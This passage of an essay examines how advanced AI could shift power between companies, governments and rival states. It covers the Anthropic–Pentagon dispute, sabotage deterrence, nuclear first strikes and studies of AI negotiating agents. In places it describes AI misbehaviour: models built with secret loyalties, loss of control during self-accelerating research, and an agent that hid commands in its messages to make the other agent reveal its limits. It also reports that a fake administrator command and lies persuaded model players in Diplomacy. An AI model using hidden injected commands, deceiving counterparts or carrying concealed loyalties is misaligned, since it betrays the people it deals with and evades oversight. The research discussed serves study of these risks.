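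On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree because it has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

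Neither side has clearly won. Anthropic kept its two limits but lost its Pentagon contracts, and it estimates that it lost billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Pentagon was able to punish the company, but by the August ruling it had not forced Anthropic to drop the limits, and officials were discussing how to use the company's newer model, Mythos.

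### Whether governments can overrule the companies

People who doubt that companies will hold control point out that governments have soldiers, police and the power to make laws. A company's data centres stand on some government's territory, and a legislature could nationalise them. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that an American administration might not need a new law, though nobody has tested in court whether the act gives it that power.

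This is a strong reply to the fear that executives will rule. It does little to answer the fear that a few people will rule, because officials who compel a company take control of its AI. The power to override a developer's limits would help a head of government get AI that would never refuse him, if he wanted it.

Many people still think the government should have this power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier essential to military operations keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Unlike the president, Amodei was not elected. But "lawful" is a weak limit where the law has not caught up with what AI can do. A legislature could write Anthropic's two restrictions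 into law, which would answer Thayer's objection and bind every supplier equally.

### Whether competition, courts and staff keep control divided

Competition between developers helps most against secret loyalties, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Suppose there is a one-in-twenty chance that a supplier has built in a secret loyalty. With three independent suppliers, the chance that at least one has done so rises to 14 per cent, but the chance that all three have falls to one in 8,000. A disloyal system would therefore almost certainly face at least one loyal system.

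Competition is much less useful against a leader who wants obedient AI, because he can choose the supplier with the fewest scruples. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers to choose from. In January he had ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause. Seventeen former security officials warned the appeals court that companies could not keep safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get them blacklisted (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

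The courts did restrain the government in August, but that was six months after Trump's order. In April the appeals court had declined to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case was pending, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". That delay may be tolerable in a contract dispute, but a coup can be over in days, and a court ruling against it would depend on officials, soldiers or machines to carry it out.

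Employees can act faster. Staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. Engineers could also refuse to build a secret loyalty into a model, or could expose one. Their power depends on being needed, as a soldier's does. If Claude takes over more of Anthropic's research, fewer people will know how the company trains its models, and a refusal by any of them will matter less.

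Developers might supply some of the missing resistance by training military and government AI systems to refuse orders that break the constitution, much as treaty-following agents would refuse to break a treaty. But citizens would then have as much trouble as a rival state would in checking which systems were actually in use.

### Sharing access without giving it to everyone

The simplest answer to exclusive access would be to give everyone the best models, but the British tests of Astra suggest why few developers would release a model with its hacking abilities to everyone. If a million people had a model that might let a small group seize a government, some of them would want to use it to shut down hospitals. Drago and Laine want to spread AI widely, but they also want to strengthen defences against AI catastrophes, partly because people often cite the fear of such catastrophes as a reason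 to centralise control.

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes sharing the strongest systems among several groups that can watch one another. For example, a legislature's auditors and an independent testing institute could have the same model as the president's staff, with a record of what each group used it for. Few people would be able to misuse the model, and a president who planned a coup would face opponents with equally good AI. But someone would have to choose the groups. OpenAI now chooses who gets Astra's full cyber abilities, and a law that took that choice away from the company would have to give it to someone the president could not simply replace.

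## The case that rivals would keep control divided

A leading state needs time to turn better AI into dominance, and other states could use that time to attack, sabotage the leader's AI projects or negotiate limits on them. If all of this failed, some of those states would still have nuclear weapons.

These options make it hard for the leader to dominate a nuclear-armed rival. If the leader's AI will soon be able to disarm the rival, the rival has a reason to act beforehand, while its weapons still work. If the AI will never be able to do that, the rival can keep refusing the leader's terms. The leader can therefore dominate the rival only if its AI can disarm the rival and the rival finds out too late to act.

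### Why a coming lead could start a war

In the province example, A would win a war with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B. Suppose AI will soon raise A's chance of victory to 0.95, and A can then reopen any earlier deal. War will then be worth 95 − 10 = 85 to A, so B can expect to keep at most 15. B does better by fighting now, even though both sides would prefer a lasting deal.

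This is the commitment problem that, in Fearon's model, tempts a declining state to fight early. A could sincerely promise never to reopen the deal, but once it had the AI it would have little reason to keep the promise. To avoid war, A has to bind itself, but it need not give up AI entirely. If inspectors could assure B that A's chance of victory would never exceed 0.8, B could still expect up to 30 later and would gain nothing by fighting now. A coming lead therefore makes diplomacy more urgent, because the two sides need a binding agreement before the lead arrives.

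The speed of the change also matters. Suppose the province yields 10 a year for ten years and a war settles who gets the rest. If A's chance of victory jumps to 0.95 after one year, B would fight even if A gave it the whole first year's yield, because B could expect at most 14.5 from the other nine years, or 24.5 in all. If A's chance rises by only 0.05 a year, B could still expect 21.5 from fighting a year from now, so A can keep the peace by giving B 8.5 this year. A can make smaller and smaller payments in later years until B has nothing to gain from war.

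Leaders have to act on forecasts of all this. If B expects 40 without the shift and 15 with it, B will fight when it thinks the shift is more than 40 per cent likely, whether or not A's AI really works. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, similarly thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how fast it is really advancing (*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He adds that China may not want to attack American projects, and might prefer to let the Americans make the discoveries, copy them and try to put them to better use.

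### Deterrence by sabotage

B may do better by sabotaging A's AI project than by going to war. If sabotage preserved the old balance but reduced B's payoff by 5, B could expect about 40 − 5 = 35, more than it would get by fighting.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will threaten to sabotage any AI project that could make a rival dominant, and that the threat will discourage such projects. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

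Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea against its critics. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no people involved. A state that started one might reach superintelligence long before anyone else or lose control of the result, and either outcome would endanger other states. They think sabotage is feasible because large data centres are hard to hide underground, most AI companies have lax security, and powerful states could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years.

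To keep this from escalating into war, Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to explain which activities they would disrupt and to respond in small steps. A state might begin by covertly sabotaging a training run, and turn to overt attacks only if its rival continued. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic, and they hope that inspections will eventually supplement spying. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would not kill civilians.

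Mazarr, Mueller and their RAND colleague Iskander Rehman doubt that the threat would stop a determined state. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed the project, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that kept going would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and that ignoring warnings would reveal its intentions. This is a weaker claim than deterrence, because the project would continue, but a delay of a few months could let a rival that was only a few months behind catch up.

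Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. They are right that governments would have a motive for sabotage even without a published doctrine. A public doctrine could still make matters worse if it led officials to believe they should attack when in doubt.

### Seeing the danger in time

A government that relies on sabotage has to know when to use it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks both the United States and China would often get this wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence. Or they might miss a new algorithm that mattered more than chips. DeepSeek's R1 model, which needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors,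 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations.

Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance in any year that a rival makes a dash for superintelligence. Spies would detect a real attempt 90 per cent of the time, but would also raise the alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. Then 73 per cent of alarms would be false, and a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had made no such attempt.

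Arnold points out that an agent who can monitor a rival's research can also steal it, so the rival has good reason to keep out even well-meaning observers. The rival may also spread false information to seem less advanced than it is. If both sides fear a sudden breakthrough, each may want to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous research as a red line, which is clear in principle but hard to observe. At Anthropic, people still supervise the research that Claude does. A foreign government would have to detect when that supervision stopped, and the change might not be visible from outside. Even METR, which had inside access, could not measure Anthropic's speed-up precisely, and spies would probably know less.

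Another critic, David Abecassis, fears that such research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. However, a company that automates its research a little more each month may not know when it has gone too far, whereas a government can usually tell whether it is attacking someone's power grid.

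### How sabotage could escalate

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the threat of sabotage isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also fears a "hair-trigger" balance, in which each side watches the other obsessively for a danger that neither can define. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also questions whether sabotage could keep a rival from making progress, though it agrees that states won't remain passive.

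Covert sabotage would be less provocative than missiles, but it works only while the leader's security stays within limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains that AI projects would need enough security to keep their technology from terrorists and other private groups, but not so much that rival governments could no longer see their progress and disrupt it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. It still favours deterrence and cooperation over a race.

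Secrecy makes sabotage easier to start and harder to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out an attack, because the attack still ruins the training run. But Mueller observes that a state is very hard to deter with threats of retaliation if it expects to escape blame. The victim might also blame the wrong country, or mistake an accident for an attack. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese data centre while both governments were expecting sabotage, Beijing could easily have concluded that the sabotage had begun.

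Mazarr proposes replacing threats with restraint and resilience. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, keep up in AI and make its own infrastructure hard to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience instead of trying to win or slow the race.

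This proposal conflicts with MAIM, because Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden the data centres that Hendrycks and Khoja want rivals to be able to reach. Which advice is better depends largely on how suddenly power would shift. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, much like the version of the province example where A's chances rise by 0.05 a year. If he is right, a protected data centre gives rivals little reason to panic. But if AI research can suddenly begin to accelerate itself, a rival may decide to attack before the protection is complete.

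### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The programme's goal would be to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, before anyone else. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

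The first danger is war. The United States could race without a serious risk of attack only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, did not know how far it had got, or thought they could win. But if rivals did not understand superintelligence, the United States would have no one to race against. Its progress would be hard to hide, because data centres and their electricity use are hard to conceal. And if rivals thought they could win, the race would be too close for the United States to spend time on safety. Rivals that can steal the research will also keep up, and those that cannot may attack instead.

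Even if the United States avoided war, it could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman reason that gradual improvement would give other states time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage requires a very rapid leap. Engineers would find it hardest to keep control during such a leap. Finally, the few people who commanded such an AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so a country that raced to protect democracy could lose it even if it won the race.

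Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. They illustrate this with the following scores for one state.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| The state races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back scores 10*q* on average and racing scores 2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*. Holding back is better whenever *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. With scores like these, even very poor inspections could keep both sides from racing, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification need not be perfect.

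In another example in the same paper, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control, so the United States builds one. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one, compared with 11 per cent in the table. The threshold is higher because winning the race alone is safe nine times out of ten in this example, whereas in the table it is nearly as bad as a general race.

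The argument therefore depends on how dangerous winning the race would be. Leaders who trust their engineers, their country's constitution and their ability to avoid a war will not see a trust dilemma. They will think racing is in their interest even if the other side holds back, so an agreement would need strict inspection and penalties. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons to think such leaders would be wrong, but their states would still act on that belief.

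Inspectors would also have to know what to look for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists whose work Katzke and Futerman use, find that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and inspectors can check them without learning other secrets. Most AI meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and would not yet be part of the economy. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less compute.

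A more immediate difficulty is that there may be no separate project to inspect. Anthropic, which sells Claude to the public, is also automating its own research, and each new model is both a product and a step towards the next one. Negotiators of a treaty that banned only superintelligence would face the red-line problem again, because they would have to decide which commercial model was too powerful to allow. In their chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Volpe suggest instead that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example with distinct hardware. This would make some agreements easier to check, but it wouldn't stop a commercial model from becoming too powerful.

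Katzke and Futerman expect the two sides to keep a treaty mainly because they fear war. But if one side discovered late that the other was cheating, it would face the same choice between waiting and attacking that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Whether a first strike could succeed

A lead in AI would be much less frightening if it could not overcome nuclear weapons. A state's second-strike force is the nuclear weapons that would survive a first attack and could be used to retaliate. To dominate a state with such a force, whoever led in AI would have to destroy or disable that force, or intercept the surviving missiles in flight.

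If B has 200 warheads and A's first strike would destroy each with probability 0.98, independently of the others, four would survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, A would need a probability of about 0.9997 for each warhead, or roughly one failure in 3,900.

But the warheads may not survive or be destroyed independently. A submarine can carry many warheads, and sinking it destroys them all. The next table shows how much this matters if A destroys each launcher or submarine with probability 0.98. On average, four warheads survive in every row.

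| Where B keeps its 200 warheads | Chance that none survives | Success rate A needs per target for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One on each of 200 launchers | 1.8% | 99.97% |
| Four on each of 50 launchers | 36% | 99.90% |
| Twenty on each of 10 submarines | 82% | 99.5% |

A government that feared a first strike could therefore make itself much safer by spreading the same warheads over more launchers. Submarines are also harder to find than most launchers, so A might be far below 0.98 against them.

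Errors on the attacker's side can also be linked. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that A's AI has located everything correctly and the strike destroys all 200 warheads, and a 10 per cent chance that a hidden flaw in its software leaves half of them intact. The strike would probably succeed, but A would run a one-in-ten risk of retaliation with 100 warheads. A also could not reliably tell whether the risk was one in ten or one in three, because it could never rehearse the whole attack against the real target.

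Fearon emphasises this in his own chapter of the collection, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*. A first strike depends on thousands of steps that must all go right the first time, and he cannot see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. He thinks AI is unlikely to give any state high confidence that it could disarm a rival whose nuclear forces are well prepared.

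### Submarines, mobile missiles and command systems

To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find its submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons, and destroy them at almost the same time. AI could help by combining data from satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors. Fearon cites Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that this task could be impossible for any computer, because the necessary information may be missing and the number of possibilities grows too fast. The defender can use decoys to make the task harder.

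A defender could also change where it keeps its weapons. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior, where enemy ships and submarines could not reach them. Fearon credits this idea to his colleague Andrew Lim. Commanders could also choose routes and hiding places at random, so that an AI could not predict them from past habits.

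An attack on command systems would not require finding every weapon. If AI could cut the links between a government and its forces, all 200 warheads might stay on the ground, however widely the government had scattered them. This is probably the clearest way for all of them to fail together. Fearon answers that states already keep nuclear systems largely separate from outside networks and could separate them further. Officers could check orders against printed tables of random codes. Breaking the links would also disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy them or overthrow the government before it recovered.

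Fearon is less certain here than about submarines. Some messages have to travel by radio, and he says only that he would be surprised if clever methods could not protect them. He sets aside the possibility that an AI could brainwash or blackmail the officers themselves, and offers no defence against it, though he adds that a country in that position might have at least five worse problems than nuclear weapons.

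Other specialists take the danger more seriously. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead in AI could weaken the restraint that nuclear weapons have imposed since the late 1950s. A successful first strike could start and finish a war between great powers within hours. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined AI's effect on deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They told Luisa Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that if AI did undermine deterrence, it could let a state threaten and dominate its adversaries as no other state can. They think the stakes of the AI race depend on whether AI would have that effect.

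An older RAND study suggested that AI could upset nuclear deterrence by 2040. The main concern, according to ScienceBlog's *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability*, was that AI might encourage people to take apocalyptic risks, more than that machines might start a war. That danger exists even if a successful first strike is not feasible. Fearon, too, thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but worries about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. A government that believed its submarines were no longer safe might fire early, even if it was wrong.

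### Missile defence

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder than a disarming strike. The defender would have to track missiles that can change course in flight and tell them apart from decoys. Its opponent could add more missiles and decoys until the calculations became impossible.

However, an attacker could combine an imperfect strike with an imperfect defence. If A's first strike destroys each of B's 200 warheads with probability 0.98, the chance that none survives is only 1.8 per cent. If A's defences then stop each survivor with probability 0.9, the chance that none gets through rises to 67 per cent. Defences that would be hopeless against all 200 warheads can be very useful after the strike, which leaves about four on average. Fearon considers strikes and defences separately, so he may understate how much moderate progress on both could achieve.

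B would respond, but relying only on more warheads would be expensive. It would need about 2,000, ten times as many as before, to bring A's chance back down to 1.8 per cent. B would probably look for weapons that missile defences cannot stop. Russia seems to have done so already. It has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself, partly because it was worried about American missile defences. Fearon also suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's cities before a war began. He notes that traffickers get huge quantities of drugs past border guards, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

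Such measures might preserve deterrence while making the world more dangerous, because a bomb hidden in a foreign city could go off by accident or be stolen. They also take time. If a leader in AI improved its sensors and defences within months, it could have an advantage before a rival had redesigned its submarines. That would give the rival a reason to start early, and both sides a reason to discuss limits on missile defence.

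### What a surviving arsenal can protect

A secure second-strike force could remove B's reason to fight early in the province example. Say A values the cities it might lose at 1,000, ten times as much as the province. If a future war carried a 5 per cent risk of losing them, the expected damage to A from war would rise from 10 to 60. With a 95 per cent chance of winning the province, war would be worth 95 − 60 = 35 to A, so B could demand up to 65. Any risk above 1.5 per cent would let B demand more than the 30 it could get by fighting now.

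This assumes that B might use nuclear weapons over a province, although A could destroy B in return. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can win even if its army is weaker. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a government's survival much better than they protect a distant island. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, but its weapons make it very risky to invade, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up.

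Fearon infers that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed one. But the leader in Davidson's scenario, which outgrows the rest of the world, would not need to conquer anybody. It could claim the energy and minerals of space while its rivals' nuclear weapons still protected their territory. The rivals could threaten nuclear war to stop it, but they might struggle to convince anyone that they would risk their cities over an asteroid.

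Most states have no nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that better AI could help an army take territory from them, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A leader in AI might therefore gain strategic control over many countries while a few nuclear powers still refused its terms. The weaker countries could seek protection from one of those powers, and would have to negotiate for it. Or they could build their own nuclear weapons, which Fearon thinks AI might make easier.

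## How well AI agents bargain

States will need good negotiators as long as they need each other's agreement. Researchers have begun to test how well AI agents negotiate, using a board game, sales talks, an invented world economy and arguments with strangers. The agents reach agreements easily and sometimes outperform people, but some of what helps them win would be of little use to a diplomat.

### Cicero and the board game Diplomacy

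In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power just before the First World War. They negotiate in private before each turn and then submit their moves, and the rules don't bind them to their promises. A player needs allies to get ahead but eventually has to betray them to win alone.

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a planning engine with a language model to play the board game Diplomacy. The engine predicted the other players' moves, partly from their messages, and chose Cicero's own. The language model then wrote messages to fit the plan. If Cicero was playing France and the engine chose to send a fleet to Portugal, the messages to France's neighbours reflected that move. In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game.

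The league results did not show how much the messages had helped. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 24 games, each between copies of Cicero and two to four people who knew that an AI was playing. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 even if all players had been equally skilled. It also finished with more territory on average than people did with each of the seven powers. As Austria, Cicero ended with an average of 7.9 supply centres, the provinces that decide the game, and people with 1.0.

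Before each round of talks, people entered their planned moves and the software logged Cicero's. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient then made a suggested move they had not planned. People succeeded in 21.1 per cent of their attempts to persuade other people, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent.

In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, three of the seven copies could send messages. Copies that could discuss their moves did better by 0.2 of a supply centre than copies that sent random messages from old games, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Cicero seems to have won mainly because it calculated better than its opponents, and only slightly, if at all, because it persuaded them.

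Cicero appeared to break its promises less often than people did, but people trusted it less. Software that compared messages with moves found broken commitments in 0.76 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to each other. The comparison is rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real and it could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance. People suspected a lie in 14.4 per cent of the messages they got from Cicero, twice the rate for messages from other people. They also lied in about 5 per cent of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2 per cent of their messages to each other. If a government built an honest agent, other states might therefore neither believe it nor feel obliged to be honest in return.

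### General-purpose models at the same board

Meta trained Cicero only to play Diplomacy. For *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues built software that lets almost any language model play the full game without special training. The software turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and nearby enemies for each unit, and keeps a private diary for each player. A fairly small model can finish a game for about a dollar.

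Duffy and colleagues compared 13 models by having each play France 20 times against six copies of the same small model. Larger models generally did better. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two unnamed models. All 13 models still made elementary mistakes, and the game rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of their orders as invalid.

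The two best models were OpenAI's o3 and the Chinese model Kimi K2. o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2 when the players could not talk, but the gap fell to a statistically insignificant 0.65 points when they could. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take its neighbours' territory because it had formed such good relationships with them. That reluctance is a weakness in a game of conquest, but many foreign ministries would value it in a negotiator.

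Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion directly. They had every other power start out considering Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve its relations by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods and shifted the other powers' attitudes more than twice as far. One small model played all the powers Turkey was trying to win over, so other models may be harder to fool.

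The instructions made a large difference too. Another small model won three games in ten as France with plain instructions, and nine in ten after Duffy and colleagues told it to attack more. So a poor result in such a test may reflect poor instructions rather than a limit on what the model can do.

### Warm agents and dominant agents

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. A second model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance.

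Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the lease and job talks, which covered several issues, this earned them more points overall, even though they got less from each deal than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more from each deal, but they created less total value for the two sides and were no more likely to reach agreement.

Whether a warm or a cold style works better depends on what happens if talks fail. Suppose a warm agent closes 80 per cent of its deals for 50 points each, and a cold one closes 60 per cent for 60 points each. If failure earns nothing, the warm agent does better, averaging 40 points to the cold one's 36. If each side can fall back on an alternative worth 40 points, the cold agent does better, averaging 52 points to the warm one's 48. A state that can manage without a treaty might therefore choose a tougher agent than a state that badly needs one.

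The agent that claimed the most value cheated by hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its position. It then pressed for terms close to the other agent's limit. Other agents rated it among the least satisfying 4 per cent to deal with, so it did not win the overall prize. Before each negotiation, the winner reasoned in private notes about its goals, its limits and the other side's priorities. Its instructions also protected those notes from its opponents. It reached agreement in 81 per cent of its negotiations.

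Hidden commands would be a serious problem for a foreign ministry. In the province example, B's agent could use them to trick A's agent into revealing that A would accept as little as 50. B's agent could then offer exactly 50 and keep the whole bargaining range for B. A human envoy can also let a secret slip, but if an agent ran on a widely available model, a rival could test thousands of phrasings on a copy of it beforehand.

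### Agents compared with a rational bargainer

A contest between agents shows which one is best, but not whether any of them bargains well. Liang and Xu (2026) compared agents with a mathematical solution to the same problem in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. In their problem, a seller can make goods for 30 each, and a buyer can resell them for 60. The two have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (around 80 units) or low (around 40), but the seller knows only that both are equally likely. A buyer who expects high demand has a reason to pretend it will be low, just as Fearon's states have a reason to misstate their costs of war.

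The two sides take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and a deal is worth less to them the longer it takes. A side with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps 90 per cent of the value after each round of delay, so a profit of 100 agreed in the third round is worth 81. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth 16. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side does as well as it can against the other's strategy and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers.

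Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table shows the results of the 2,160 in which a model negotiated with a copy of itself.

| | AI agents | Rational benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 98.9% | 100% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible gains, ignoring delay | 95.4% | 100% |
| Share of possible gains, counting delay | 66.2% | 96.4% |

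The agents were slow to find good deals. Sellers who made the first offer usually proposed about 60 units, midway between high and low demand, although a better offer would have led the buyer to reveal which level of demand it expected. Buyers with high demand sometimes pretended that it was low, but they did so least when they were impatient, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The penalty for delay is partly artificial, since a round between two agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test. In diplomacy, most of the delay would come from waiting for ministers to reply.

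Some agents also agreed to lose money, despite instructions to reject any loss. The best model from each company never accepted a loss-making contract in these tests, but the cheapest models did so in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. GPT-4o-mini was the worst, at 36.2 per cent. Every agent in the negotiation competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, so its results warrant caution. Warmth might matter less, or differently, between agents that can reliably tell a good deal from a bad one.

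The agents also divided the gains more evenly than theory predicts. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, a rational buyer would have got about 13 per cent of the gains, but the AI buyers got 40.2 per cent. When the seller was less patient, a rational buyer would have got about 91 per cent, but the AI buyers got 70.9 per cent. If agents negotiating for states did the same, a weak state would get better terms than its position justified, and the stronger state would have good reason to give its agent different instructions.

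A government could also tell its agent to act more patiently than the government really was. Patience affected the division more than any other factor Liang and Xu varied in these tests, and it is easy to change in an agent's instructions. However, each agent received the other's discount factor from the software and had no reason to doubt it. A real opponent would want a reason to believe that the other side could wait.

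### From agreements to results

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading if nobody checks what happens afterwards. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), agents represent six invented countries over five simulated years. They bargain once a year over tariffs and how much of a product each partner may supply. The software turns feasible signed agreements into policy, calculates the resulting trade and updates each country's economy. An exporter that can produce 100 units but has promised 80 to one customer and 60 to another will deliver about 57 and 43 if both have equal priority. Agreements also affect countries outside them. If an importer promises one supplier 30 per cent of its market, the others have to share the remaining 70 per cent.

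A basic agent told to reason step by step reached agreement 75 per cent of the time, but its countries met only 43.6 per cent of their trade targets. Kong and colleagues built another agent that recorded which partners had delivered and which deals had helped, and changed its plans accordingly. It reached agreement 85 per cent of the time, 10 percentage points more often than the basic agent, but met 71.3 per cent of its targets, an improvement of almost 28 points.

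The better agent improved with experience. Over 20 consecutive games, its average score on a 100-point index of economic health rose from 58.2 to 73.2. A version that forgot everything between games started at almost the same level but reached only 65.2. Human diplomats learn from experience over a career, and the experiment suggests that an agent could acquire some of the same knowledge without retraining.

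Kong and colleagues say they did not intend the simulation to model real diplomacy, but real diplomacy has the same basic problem. In the Kennedy Round, for example, Congress did not approve part of the deal. Kong and colleagues designed both the agent and the world they tested it in, so the agent may have an advantage it would lose elsewhere. Every language-model agent again ran on GPT-4o-mini.

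### Persuading people

Diplomats also have to persuade people outside the negotiations, such as voters and journalists. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI is better at persuading people than experts are, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The research team included members of the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

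In most of the experiments, paid volunteers rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with someone who argued for it, and then rated it again. They did not know whether they were writing to a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had helped choose the topics, had prepared for about eight hours and could win a £1,000 prize. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters. The debaters were still 4.1 points behind after two four-hour sessions spent practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

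The AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied almost at once with about 294 words, whereas a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Under the limits, it also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did.

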